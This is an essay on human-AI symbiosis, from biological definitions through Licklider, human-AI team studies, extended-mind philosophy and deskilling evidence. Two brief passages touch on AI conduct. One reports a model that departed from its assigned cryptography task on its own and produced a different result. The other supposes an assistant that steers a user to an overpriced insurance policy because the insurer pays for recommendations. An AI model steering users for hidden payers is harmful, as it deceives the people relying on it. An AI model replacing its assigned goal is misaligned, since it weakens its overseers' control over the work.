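# Human-AI Symbiosis and What It Would Have to Preserve of Humanity

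## Symbiosis and the meanings of "human"

Human-AI symbiosis is the idea that people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems could live or work so closely together that both would gain. The American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider borrowed the term from biology and applied it to computing in a 1960 paper. People have since used it, or similar terms, for devices that hold part of a person's memory, brain implants, a bargain between humanity and its machines, and an evolutionary union of the two. Anyone who recommends such a partnership should explain what it ought to preserve of humanity. The answer depends on what one takes a human being to be, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about AI.

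### Living together, with or without benefit

Albert Bernhard Frank coined the term "symbiotismus" in 1877 for lichens, in which a fungus and a photosynthetic partner live together, and he meant a relationship that benefits both. A year later the mycologist Anton de Bary defined symbiosis as "the living together of unlike organisms", regardless of who benefits. Biologists argued over the two senses for some 130 years, and according to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses*, the broad one has prevailed in textbooks. Garcia and Gerardo (2014), in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*, suspect that the narrow sense has misled biologists into assuming that when a host does well, the microbes inside it do too. In the broad sense, a tapeworm and its human host live in symbiosis, so proposing symbiosis with AI does not specify who would benefit.

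Biologists sort symbioses by their effect on each partner. A mutualism benefits both. Cheam and Nishiguchi (2024), in *Symbiosis*, give the example of a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The female wasp crawls into the fig, lays her eggs in some of the flowers inside and leaves pollen on others. A flower with a larva in it makes no seed, so the tree loses some seeds, but without the wasp it would get no pollination at all. In commensalism, one partner benefits and the other is unaffected. Certain Amazonian frogs, for example, lay their eggs in the fruit capsules of the Brazil nut tree without affecting the tree. In parasitism, one partner benefits and the other is harmed. Dodder, a plant with no roots and no photosynthesis, coils around another plant's stem, grows an organ into it and draws off water and sugar. Cheam and Nishiguchi place all of these on a continuum, and a partner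 can move along it.

Symbioses also differ in how much the partners need each other. Dependence is obligate when an organism cannot complete its life cycle without the other. Figs and their wasps depend on each other this way, while dodder depends just as completely on a host that would do better alone. The relationship is facultative, or optional, when each partner can live without the other. In endosymbiosis, one partner lives inside the other, often inside its cells. For example, one single-celled organism lives in water with little or no oxygen, where its own energy-producing parts no longer work, and carries bacteria that make its energy from nitrates.

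In parts of Africa, people have an optional mutualism with a wild bird, the greater honeyguide, which leads them to bees' nests. The people subdue the bees, break the nest open and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax, which it could otherwise hardly ever reach, according to *Guides and cheats*. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025) interviewed 80 honey-hunters, 77 of whom had used the birds to find nests. Of the 79 who answered a question about selling honey, only 12 relied on those sales to any significant degree. Honey-hunting there is mostly a pastime of boys who herd cattle, and many continue it in their spare time as adults. Both the bird and the boys get food, but a biologist who counted only survival and offspring would miss a good part of why the boys follow the bird. With AI, too, it is not obvious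 what counts as a gain for a human partner, and fitness is a poor guide to it.

### Better off than without the partner

Whatever the measure, an organism benefits from a partner if it does better than it would without one. Biologists test this by comparing organisms that have the partner with organisms that lack it, but Garcia and Gerardo point out that researchers do this routinely for hosts and rarely for the microbes inside them. The few results are mixed. Strains of bacteria that are common in bobtail squid maintain their numbers inside the squid but decline in untreated seawater, which is decent evidence that they benefit. Algae inside corals grow more slowly than their free-living relatives while photosynthesizing at about the same rate, which suggests that their energy goes into feeding the coral. They might still leave more descendants inside a coral than outside one, though. Where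 nobody has shown a benefit, Garcia and Gerardo think the microbes may be closer to prisoners or farmed crops than to equal partners. Even a growing population isn't always evidence of benefit, since ranching increases the number of cattle but most of them die before they breed.

Dependence is more often misleading, because it is easily mistaken for benefit. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modeled pairs in which neither partner can live alone. Within a single host, selection favors symbionts that take more for themselves, but hosts whose symbionts give more leave more offspring. The first effect is stronger in most of the conditions they examined, especially when each host holds many symbionts or when symbionts pass from host to host. The host evolves countermeasures, but it often ends up no better off than before the two began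 to coevolve, and by then it cannot live without the symbiont. Biologists call this "addictive symbiosis". These results come from equations and simulations, so they show that need without benefit is possible and under which conditions to expect it, but not how common it is in nature.

"Without the partner" can mean either that the partner is removed now or that the partnership never began. If a dependent organism dies when its partner is removed, that shows that it needs the partner. To show that it benefits, one has to compare it with how it would have fared if the partnership had never begun. Suppose an accountant has used an AI system for ten years and can no longer do the work unaided. Switching the system off would be a disaster for the accountant, but the size of the disaster does not show whether those ten years left the accountant better off.

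Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies the second reading to AI. Under this definition, a relationship between humans and AI is mutualistic only if each does better than it would without the other, and for humans the comparison is with life before AI. Life before AI is a workable but imperfect proxy for life without it, since a world without AI would have kept changing.

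### Whether the word fits AI at all

Textbooks define symbiosis as a relationship between living organisms of different species. An AI system is not an organism and belongs to no species, so a strict reading of the definition rules out symbiosis between humans and AI. Some researchers want to loosen the definition. In September 2026 a working group met at the Santa Fe Institute, a center for research on complex systems, to ask whether symbiogenesis, the process in which separate organisms combine into a new form of life, could describe what is happening between people and AI. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* says the organizers borrowed a framework that normally covers only living things because AI systems have energy, learning and agency in common with living things. Google paid for part of the meeting and employs two of the four organizers. These resemblances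 may well justify the comparison as a way of thinking about how two systems fit together, but they don't show that an AI can be better or worse off.

That second problem seems the harder one to biologists and philosophers alike, because mutualism needs two parties that can gain. Many philosophers hold that a being has interests only if it has at least a rudimentary mental life, such as consciousness or a capacity for pleasure and pain. If AI systems have none, an AI that gets more electricity gains nothing, any more than a car gains from a full tank. Mohseni avoids this problem by identifying an AI's preferences by what it reliably does, without making claims about its inner states. This is enough to calculate gains and losses, but it leaves open whether any of the gains matter to the AI. Mohseni also notes that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party to the relationship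 is the people who control it. In that case, a user who asks what "the AI" gains may be asking about a company.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, would drop the language of partnership. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reports that he wants designers to stop picturing intelligent teammates and speak of powerful tools instead, partly because talk of teammates blurs who is responsible. This worry is fair, and it applies to "symbiosis" too. De Bary's broad sense of the word is the least harmful because it implies only closeness.

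Humans and AI are already closely connected. In 2026 researchers study a person and an AI system as a single working unit. Tong's review of that research finds that such pairs tend to do worse than the AI alone at judgments and decisions, but that pairing helps with creating content and formulating problems. Tong also warns that people's own skills can erode as they use AI. AI depends on humans too. Mohseni, writing in November, lists the labor, chips and infrastructure that humans supply to AI, and thinks AI would stop needing humans only if it could do all human work and robots could run the supply chain for computing. That month James Evans of the University of Chicago, one of the Santa Fe organizers, described the possibility that AI "in some sense becomes part of us".

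### Four questions inside "what defines humanity"

If AI might become part of people, it matters what defines humanity. That question can mean at least four things: what sets humans apart from everything else, what all humans share, what gives humans moral standing, or what people value about being human. A trait can answer one of these questions but not the others, and many arguments about AI and humanity go wrong by switching from one question to another.

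Language sets humans apart from the other animals on Earth, but not all humans share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* points out that some people lack the capacity for language and are still human. What sets humans apart also depends on what else exists. Now that machines hold conversations, fluent language no longer separates people from everything they deal with, though people themselves have not changed. Someone who wanted to protect only what is unique to humans would have to stop protecting each ability once a machine learned it, but a machine's learning to converse seems like a bad reason to stop caring about conversation.

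Evolution depends on variation, and biologists have found no trait, not even a genetic one, that every human must have. That leaves descent, which makes a human any organism that has human parents or belongs to the same network of mating and reproduction. But descent is a poor candidate for what to protect from AI, because hardly any arrangement threatens it; even a person with many brain implants, for example, still has human parents.

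Moral standing is different again. A being has it if it matters morally for its own sake. A leading candidate for what confers it is the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, which humans share with most animals. More demanding candidates, such as the capacity to choose one's own ends by reasoning, do set adult humans apart, but infants lack them. Most people believe that infants have full moral standing and that most animals do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, no existing account fully explains how both beliefs could be true.

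"Human" can also refer to what people value in human life. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum includes humor and play in a list of central human capacities. A person with no sense of humor is still human and has the same claim not to be killed as anyone else, yet most people would count a future without jokes as a loss. In the eighteenth century, David Hume listed prejudice, selfishness and a habit of preferring what comes sooner among the ordinary features of human nature. These traits are highly typical of humans, but few people would build an AI system to preserve them.

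### From "natural" to "worth keeping"

Hume's list shows why a trait isn't worth keeping just because it is natural to us. "Natural" may mean that the trait is common among humans, that evolution produced it, or that nobody brought it about on purpose, and none of these is a reason to keep it. The philosopher Edouard Machery counts traits as part of human nature when they are common among humans and evolution explains them, and he accepts that human nature can change. On his account, dark skin stopped being part of human nature about 7,000 years ago, if that is when human skin color became varied. Nobody needs to regret that change.

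The claim that a trait is part of human nature supports preserving it only with another premise, such as that the trait makes lives go better or that people have a right to it. Once stated, that premise provides nearly all of the support, and the claim about nature could often be dropped. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to build the premise into the idea of human nature itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right that this step needs an argument every time. Likewise, the fact that a trait is an accident of evolution, or is likely to change anyway, doesn't make it acceptable to discard.

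Facts about humans still matter, because they bear on what harm an arrangement would do. A newborn's brain is less than 30 percent of its adult size and keeps growing at the fetal rate for a year. The infant is already taking in the world through its senses during that year, so its early surroundings shape it to an unusual degree. Anyone considering handing infants over to machines would need to know this, but the reason to hesitate would be concern for the child.

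### Three questions for every case

Any proposal to unite people with AI therefore has to answer three questions. The first is what it joins, which could be a worker and a program, a brain and an implant, or two whole populations. The second is who gains compared with how each party would do if the other did not exist, and nobody can make that comparison until the parties are identified. The third is what human thing has to be preserved. The answer "what makes us human" is incomplete until the proposer says whether that thing is distinctive, shared, the ground of moral standing or simply precious, and gives a reason for keeping it besides the fact that it is ours.

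## Licklider's man-computer symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed coupling a scientific or technical worker with a computer so closely that the two could think through a problem together. No such partnership existed yet, but he hoped that one soon would, and that it would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

Licklider took the fig tree and its wasp as his model. The definition of symbiosis he quoted requires only that two dissimilar organisms live in close association, but his example is an obligate mutualism, in which both species benefit and neither can do without the other. The comparison is also weak on the computer's side. Licklider explained at length what people would gain but named no gain for the computer. Nor did computers need a symbiotic partner the way a fig tree needs wasps to set seed, since in 1960 they were calculating payrolls without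 one.

### Who helps whom

Licklider contrasted his proposal with two arrangements that already existed. One was "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed for systems in which the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, while the machine merely extends an arm or an eye. A crane is an example. He didn't count such a system as a symbiosis because it contains only one organism.

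The other was automation that had fallen short. Engineers had tried to automate a whole system, found some functions they couldn't automate, and left those to people. These people were there "more to help than to be helped", and Licklider suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines". Someone who spends the day typing in the addresses that a mail-sorting machine couldn't read works in one. Licklider was bothered by the person's role of filling gaps in somebody else's design, though that person may be well paid and content.

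Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague, though he seems to have had in mind something like a very fast junior one. In his paper, the human contributions are fallible but "leading", and the computer has a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognizing what is relevant. Tong reads him as proposing a partnership of equals, which overstates the computer's role. Tong contrasts him with the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 described computers as tools for extending a person's own intellect.

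### Getting into a position to think

Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems and think through events as they unfolded. Computers in 1960 could do neither. They needed a fully specified problem and stopped when they reached a case the programmer hadn't foreseen, so they were no use to someone still working out what to ask. Getting an answer also took too long. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and gets a 20-foot sheet of numbers next week, after the battle is over.

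Licklider's evidence that a computer would help came from a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to log what he did during the hours he regarded as work. Keeping the log soon turned out to be the main thing he did, so he cut it back. He found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose what to attempt largely according to whether the clerical work was feasible.

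Licklider studied only himself and said he hoped he wasn't typical, but his results are still decent evidence that a machine could have saved one researcher a great deal of time. They don't show that machines couldn't do the remaining 15 percent, and he made no such claim.

Licklider divided the work by comparing the abilities of people and computers. People were flexible and could change their plans in light of new information, while computers were fast and accurate but could do only what they were programmed to do. So people would set the goals, supply the motivation, ask the questions, propose hypotheses and models, and judge the results. They would also deal with very unlikely situations, which he thought were together too common to ignore. Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models and run them against data, simulate mechanisms, plot graphs, retrieve information, and do the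 routine work between decisions. Where there was enough basis for statistical analysis, they would also make a first evaluation of possible courses of action. He expected the two contributions to blend too thoroughly in some tasks to be neatly separated.

### An interim of 10 or 500 years

Licklider attached two qualifications to this plan. People would set the goals and supply the motivation "at least in the early years", and he saw the partnership itself as temporary. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it,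 though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in human history, but he didn't discuss what people would do afterward.

Dividing work between people and machines requires some idea of what people are for, even though Licklider wasn't trying to define humanity. In his paper, people set goals, ask questions and judge answers. The arrangement would therefore preserve this role. People could keep their bodies, memories and incomes and still lose it if they ended up filling gaps in a humanly extended machine. Because he assigned the role by ability, people would hold it only as long as they were better at it than machines.

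### Pairs and the better partner

Licklider predicted that the partnership would do intellectual work much better than a person alone. People now also ask whether it would do better than a machine alone, which was hardly a question in 1960.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, covering 370 effect sizes. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in October 2024 (MIT Sloan, *Humans and AI*, 2024). Human-AI pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations, but they did 0.23 worse than whichever partner did better alone.

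The average combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either (0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (-0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns using the same procedure. People scored 81 percent at telling birds apart, the AI 73 and the pair 90. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 and the pair 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine.

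Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better partner, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experimenters measured how the AI did by itself. Those who did may have chosen unusual tasks. Better AI has not closed this gap, but it isn't clear that the gap has grown, because the uncertainty ranges of the old and new estimates overlap.

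Licklider's stated prediction has held up well. People perform better with AI than without it, at least on the task at hand (the experiments don't measure whether they lose skill by delegating). But on many tasks the AI would now do better without the person, as Licklider expected would happen when the interim period of symbiosis ended.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that a pair can beat both its members only if each can catch the other's errors. This gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right, and a doctor makes the final call, always accepting the AI's reading when it agrees with her own. If she catches half of its 100 errors, she corrects 50 scans, and the pair does better than the AI alone as long as she wrongly overrules it on fewer than 50 of the other 900.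 If the AI gets 990 right, the same doctor corrects only five scans and must wrongly overrule it on fewer than five of the 990. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found that people corrected the AI less when it had a strong advantage, which they call a "dominance trap". If the person and the AI make different mistakes, the pair can still do better than either, even when the person tends to defer too much.

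Most of these experiments did not try Licklider's plan, so their results count less against it. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, and in most of the decision tasks both partners worked out a complete answer. Licklider wanted them to do different parts of the work. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the partners separate subtasks in advance. Those three averaged a gain of 0.22 over the better partner, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 analysis, too, pairs that divided the labor did better, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this correlation may reflect other features of those experiments.

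The experiments also test only part of the human role. Their designers chose the questions and decided what would count as a right answer, so the participants had to judge answers but not decide what was worth doing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a person "ceremonially" in the loop, and on this evidence the warning is fair when the person's job is to judge answers that can be scored.

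### A proof that an AI found

Research is a better test of that because its questions are still open. In June 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao still expected something close to Licklider's division of labor. *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Willison (2026), described his view as one in which people take the creative parts of mathematics and AI does most of the technical grunt work. Four months later, two computer scientists published a result for which AI had done most of the creative work.

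The result concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the list's length. For decades nobody had lowered that exponent, and researchers had come to rely on the belief that nobody could when showing that other problems are hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved that belief in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* by lowering the exponent to 1.9992. They also disproved the matching belief about finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The savings are tiny, and the method is impractical.

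An internal model at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found the central algorithm. An employee had been using the model to study open problems in cryptography. The task was to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. Instead, in a session with no human input, the model found a faster way to solve that kind of problem, first for typical cases and then for all of them. Its algorithm adapts a known method for multiplying matrices to skip steps that lead only to unwanted entries. The two researchers had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

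Anthropic gave them the algorithm in September under a confidentiality agreement. They came to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, and replaced one component with published results. They also turned it into a data structure that refutes three more conjectures, and used Claude for help with writing, figures and checking details. They left out slightly faster versions because those were much more complicated. After the paper was finished, Anthropic used a model to check its main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

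Much of this reverses Licklider's lists of what people and machines would do. The machine supplied the leading idea, and people did much of the work of making it usable. A machine also did the final check, which he would have given to a person. But a person chose the field, and people had built the connections that made one algorithm count against so many conjectures. The two researchers decided what was worth including and what others could follow. They also state that they take full responsibility for the paper, which is not a skill.

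People contributed less to other results from 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* describes how OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems and in October released 722 manuscripts, most of which took only one prompt each. People still picked the problems. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had at first expressed doubt that it could get a result about the Riemann zeta function, but succeeded after "some encouraging prompts". Licklider did say that people would supply the motivation, though he almost certainly didn't mean encouragement of this kind.

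Computer scientists disagree about where AI leaves them. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a 25-year-old conjecture about how long certain hard problems must take to solve. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* gathered reactions from researchers who had worked on the hypothesis and were helping to organize an independent peer review of the companies' claims. Ramamohan Paturi thinks human creativity remains central to guiding research. Russell Impagliazzo would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it, and he worries that people will be left mainly to verify what AI discovers. That would make them part of a humanly extended machine, and they might lose even that role if programs like Lean do the verifying.

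### Held by skill or by right

Setting goals, asking questions and judging answers can't be what makes someone human, because anything able to fill that role could take it over. If the role did define being human, a machine that filled it as well as any person would be human, and a person who had retired and left all such work to others would not be. Hardly anyone would accept either conclusion. People can still value the role as part of being human. Impagliazzo's regret makes sense if he valued it in that way, since the theorem is just as true whoever finds it.

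The case for keeping people in charge doesn't have to depend on their skill. A surgeon knows far more than a patient about which operations work, but still needs the patient's consent because the patient has to live with the outcome. Similarly, people could have the right to set the goals of a partnership with AI because those goals shape their lives. They would keep that right even if a machine could choose better goals, and the machine would have no right to impose its choices. Licklider instead gave people the goals for the same reason he gave computers the graphs, that each was better at the task, which is why he could add "at least in the early years".

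This seems a stronger reason to keep goal-setting human, but it supports much less than Licklider's whole list. A patient's right to refuse an operation doesn't make the patient good at reading scans, and it isn't a reason to have people check answers that a machine checks better. Vaccaro and colleagues mention law, ethics, safety and AI that doesn't fit human values, any of which could justify having people check anyway and accepting a lower score.

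Goals are also hard to separate from the work that serves them. Licklider noticed in 1957 that clerical limits were determining which projects he took on. A person whose AI system prepares every option could be similarly limited, free to choose only from what the system offers. In the 3SUM case, the employee set a goal, but the model's session ended with a different result. That result was presumably welcome, but the case is a poor example of people setting the goals.

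According to Tong, Ben Shneiderman's answer is to stop treating automation and human control as a trade-off. A modern camera automatically adjusts for the light and steadies the image, while the photographer still decides what to photograph. This works well when people can tell whether they got what they wanted. A photographer can look at the picture, but someone who asks an AI system for a pension policy may not find out for 30 years. Then the right to set goals means little unless people understand the options well enough to refuse them, so the explaining that Alman and Vassilevska Williams did is more than a courtesy to readers.

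Even if people have a right to set goals for AI, they might be unable to enforce it once AI no longer needs them, so the right doesn't guarantee them bargaining power either. The right also needs a basis of its own. Patients have a say over their treatment because their lives matter and are theirs to direct, which was true before computers existed. If the same reason gives people the right to set goals for AI, their role follows from their moral standing, which people who never direct a machine also have in full.

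## Devices as parts of the mind or as parasites

Licklider assumed that the person and the computer were separate, but Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that objects outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind. Philosophers now call this the extended mind thesis. If it is right, a person and a device she relies on may be no more partners than she and her memory are, in which case their relationship would not be a symbiosis by Licklider's standard.

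### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape in one's head takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about three tenths of a second, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would probably accept that the implant was doing some of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. Their parity principle is that if a process would count as thinking in the head, it also counts as thinking outside it.

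Clark and Chalmers then apply the same reasoning to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the information was in the notebook. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked to 51st Street, and the natural explanation would be that he believed the museum was there.

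Not everything a person can look up counts as a belief. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and accepts what he reads without question. He also wrote each entry himself because he had already accepted it. Clark and Chalmers consider constant use, easy access and trust crucial. They are less sure that earlier acceptance is necessary, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing.

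One objection is that Otto has to read his notebook, while Inga simply remembers. Clark and Chalmers answer that if Otto and the notebook form a single system, reading is just a flow of information within it. That answer works only for someone who already accepts that they do. Their appeal to simplicity is better. Otto uses the notebook for nearly everything, so it is needless to add "and he believed the notebook said so" to every explanation of his behavior. The thesis covers only beliefs and some kinds of thinking, and Clark and Chalmers allow that conscious experience may depend on the brain alone.

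### Nothing sacred about the skull

Clark holds that people who think with tools are doing what humans have always done. The 1998 paper mentions long multiplication on paper, rearranging Scrabble tiles to find words, and above all language, and suggests that children's brains develop to work with such aids. *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency* quotes Clark's view that humans, more than any other creature, use "instruments, media, notations" to complement their basic abilities. If so, there was never a purely biological human mind for AI to contaminate, and neither the skin nor the skull is a boundary worth defending for its own sake. People would need to protect good integration, meaning that the tool is there when they need it and deserves their trust.

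On this view, taking away someone's device can be a serious injury. Clark told WIRED that "interference with my phone is like giving me some brain damage," a remark repeated in Slashdot's *Dumbphone Owners Have Lost Their Minds*. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings can sometimes be as bad as interfering with the person. That seems right about Otto, but it could be right even if the extended mind thesis is false. Stealing a wheelchair is much worse than stealing an armchair of the same price, whether or not the wheelchair is part of its owner's body.

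An AI assistant meets some of Otto's conditions more easily than others. It is nearly always available, and many people consult it constantly. But unlike Otto's notebook, which contains only what he put there, an assistant produces answers that its user has never seen. If she need not have accepted the information earlier, a sufficiently trusting user already believes whatever the assistant would tell her about Portuguese tax law, even if she has never thought about Portugal, which stretches the word "belief" a long way. Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would probably fail their test except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Such a person seems less unusual now than in 1998.

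*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a separate category for generative AI, "midtended" cognition, which falls between what a person directs from within and what she does through an external aid. For example, a writer who accepts a paragraph that an AI suggested didn't plan it, but she also isn't just using the AI to store or carry out her own plan.

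An assistant's contents can also change without its user's knowledge. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a new entry if someone tampered with his notebook, and leave the question open. A company that replaces the model behind an assistant does something similar to all of its users at once. The 1998 trust condition makes this worse, because the less a user questions an assistant, the better it qualifies as part of her mind, even if it serves her badly.

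### The company behind the phone

No manufacturer earns more each time Otto opens his notebook, but phone makers, or at least app makers, earn more each time someone opens a phone. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks based their 2025 reply in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* on this difference. Downes (2025) quotes their description of phones as "symbiotic partners" whose activity partly reflects the goals of the companies that make them and their apps. This makes the phone a second party to the relationship, rather than part of the user's mind as in the extended mind thesis. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* raises the question of what it would mean to pay monthly rent for part of one's mind and find adverts in it.

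Brown and Brooks say in *The six-legged smart phone*, a short version of their argument published in Open Forum, that the relationship between people and phones began as a mutualism. People got maps, messages and useful information. Phones then became nearly indispensable, and some of the most popular apps came to serve their makers and advertisers better than their users, with features designed to keep people scrolling. The harms to users now include lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders. Mutualists in nature sometimes turn into parasites in the same way, and Brown and Brooks think phones are parasites at least some of the time.

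These costs may leave users worse off than when phones served them better, or worse off than if phones had never existed. Only the second is parasitism if benefit is measured against life without the partner. A company can take a growing share of the gains while its users still benefit overall. Brown points out in ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you* how much phones have done for people with disabilities and people with diabetes. The answer probably differs from app to app, and one phone can hold both a mutualistic glucose monitor and a parasitic video feed.

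Distraction isn't always evidence that a device is a parasite, either. In *Extended mind-wandering*, Fabry and Bruineberg (2022) argue that using a phone for something unrelated to the task at hand has much in common with ordinary mind-wandering, which existed long before anyone profited from it. They also think that the business of capturing attention influences where minds now wander, so the question on their account is how much of the wandering companies cause.

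### How a fish keeps its cleaner honest

On the Great Barrier Reef, a small fish called the bluestreak cleaner wrasse sets up "cleaning stations" that larger fish visit. It eats their dead skin, loose scales and gill parasites, so both sides gain. Sometimes it cheats and nips the larger fish instead, and the victim may chase it away or stop coming back. Biologists call this policing. Brown and Brooks infer from it that a mutualism stays in balance only if the host can detect exploitation and respond to it, usually by withdrawing what the partner wants.

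Phone users can't easily do either. Companies don't advertise the features that exploit people, and banks and governments have moved so many services into apps that giving up the phone is hard. Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice can't reliably fix the relationship. They favor collective measures such as Australia's ban on social media for children, limits on features known to be addictive, and restrictions on collecting and selling personal data.

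The same test works for an AI assistant. Suppose a woman asks one to choose her home insurance. The first step is to identify the partners, who are the woman and the company that runs the assistant. The company may gain a subscription fee, a commission from the insurer and whatever she reveals about herself. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) uses game theory to ask whether chatbots are parasites that feed on the information people give them. None of the company's gains necessarily harms her, just as the wrasse's meal from honest cleaning doesn't harm the fish it cleans.

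The next step is to compare her result with a baseline. Without AI assistants, she might have spent an afternoon comparing policies and still chosen badly. If the assistant saves her the afternoon and finds a policy at least as good, she has gained, however much the company earns. Her gain is harder to judge if she talks to the assistant every day for years, because it might change what she wants as well as what she gets.

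Exploitation is harder for her to detect than for a fish, which presumably feels a bite. If the assistant recommends an overpriced policy because the insurer pays for recommendations, she sees only a sensible-looking paragraph. The conversation alone gives her nothing to compare the answer with, but she could price a few policies herself, ask a rival company's assistant, or rely on a regulator that tests assistants for bias. Some harms would also appear only later, for example if she forgot how to read an insurance policy.

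If she does catch the assistant cheating, she still has to be able to stop using it. That is hard if the assistant holds years of her records or her employer requires her to use it, even if canceling the subscription is easy. And if she can no longer compare policies unaided, her only practical alternative may be another assistant with the same incentives. So if delegation weakens people's skills, it would make it harder for her both to notice a bad recommendation and to do without the assistant that made it.

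### What happens to people who delegate

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) assigned 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Participants kept the same condition for three sessions while electrodes on the scalp (EEG) recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who went from ChatGPT to no tools showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as under-engagement. They called the downside of relying on AI "cognitive debt".

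*Your Brain on ChatGPT* is preliminary by its researchers' own description, and its critics give good reasons to treat it that way. In their comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a design like this would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, whereas the study had 18 per group. They also point out that weaker connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, and that the fourth session had no comparison group that returned to a familiar topic with the same tool as before. The original paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in that session.

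The quoting result is less alarming than it sounds, because people who let ChatGPT write much of an essay are trying to recall sentences they didn't compose. The search-engine group quoted as well as the group with no tools, so using an outside aid didn't by itself impair quoting. The study is reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay they didn't fully write, but weak evidence that they then become worse at writing.

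Colonoscopy provides a more direct test because doctors' performance is easier to measure. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

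A drop of six percentage points is large, but the study was observational. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for several differences but didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. According to The Hospitalist, the drop was bigger at centers that had started with higher detection rates. The Polish researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but unusually high rates in one period tend to fall in the next anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

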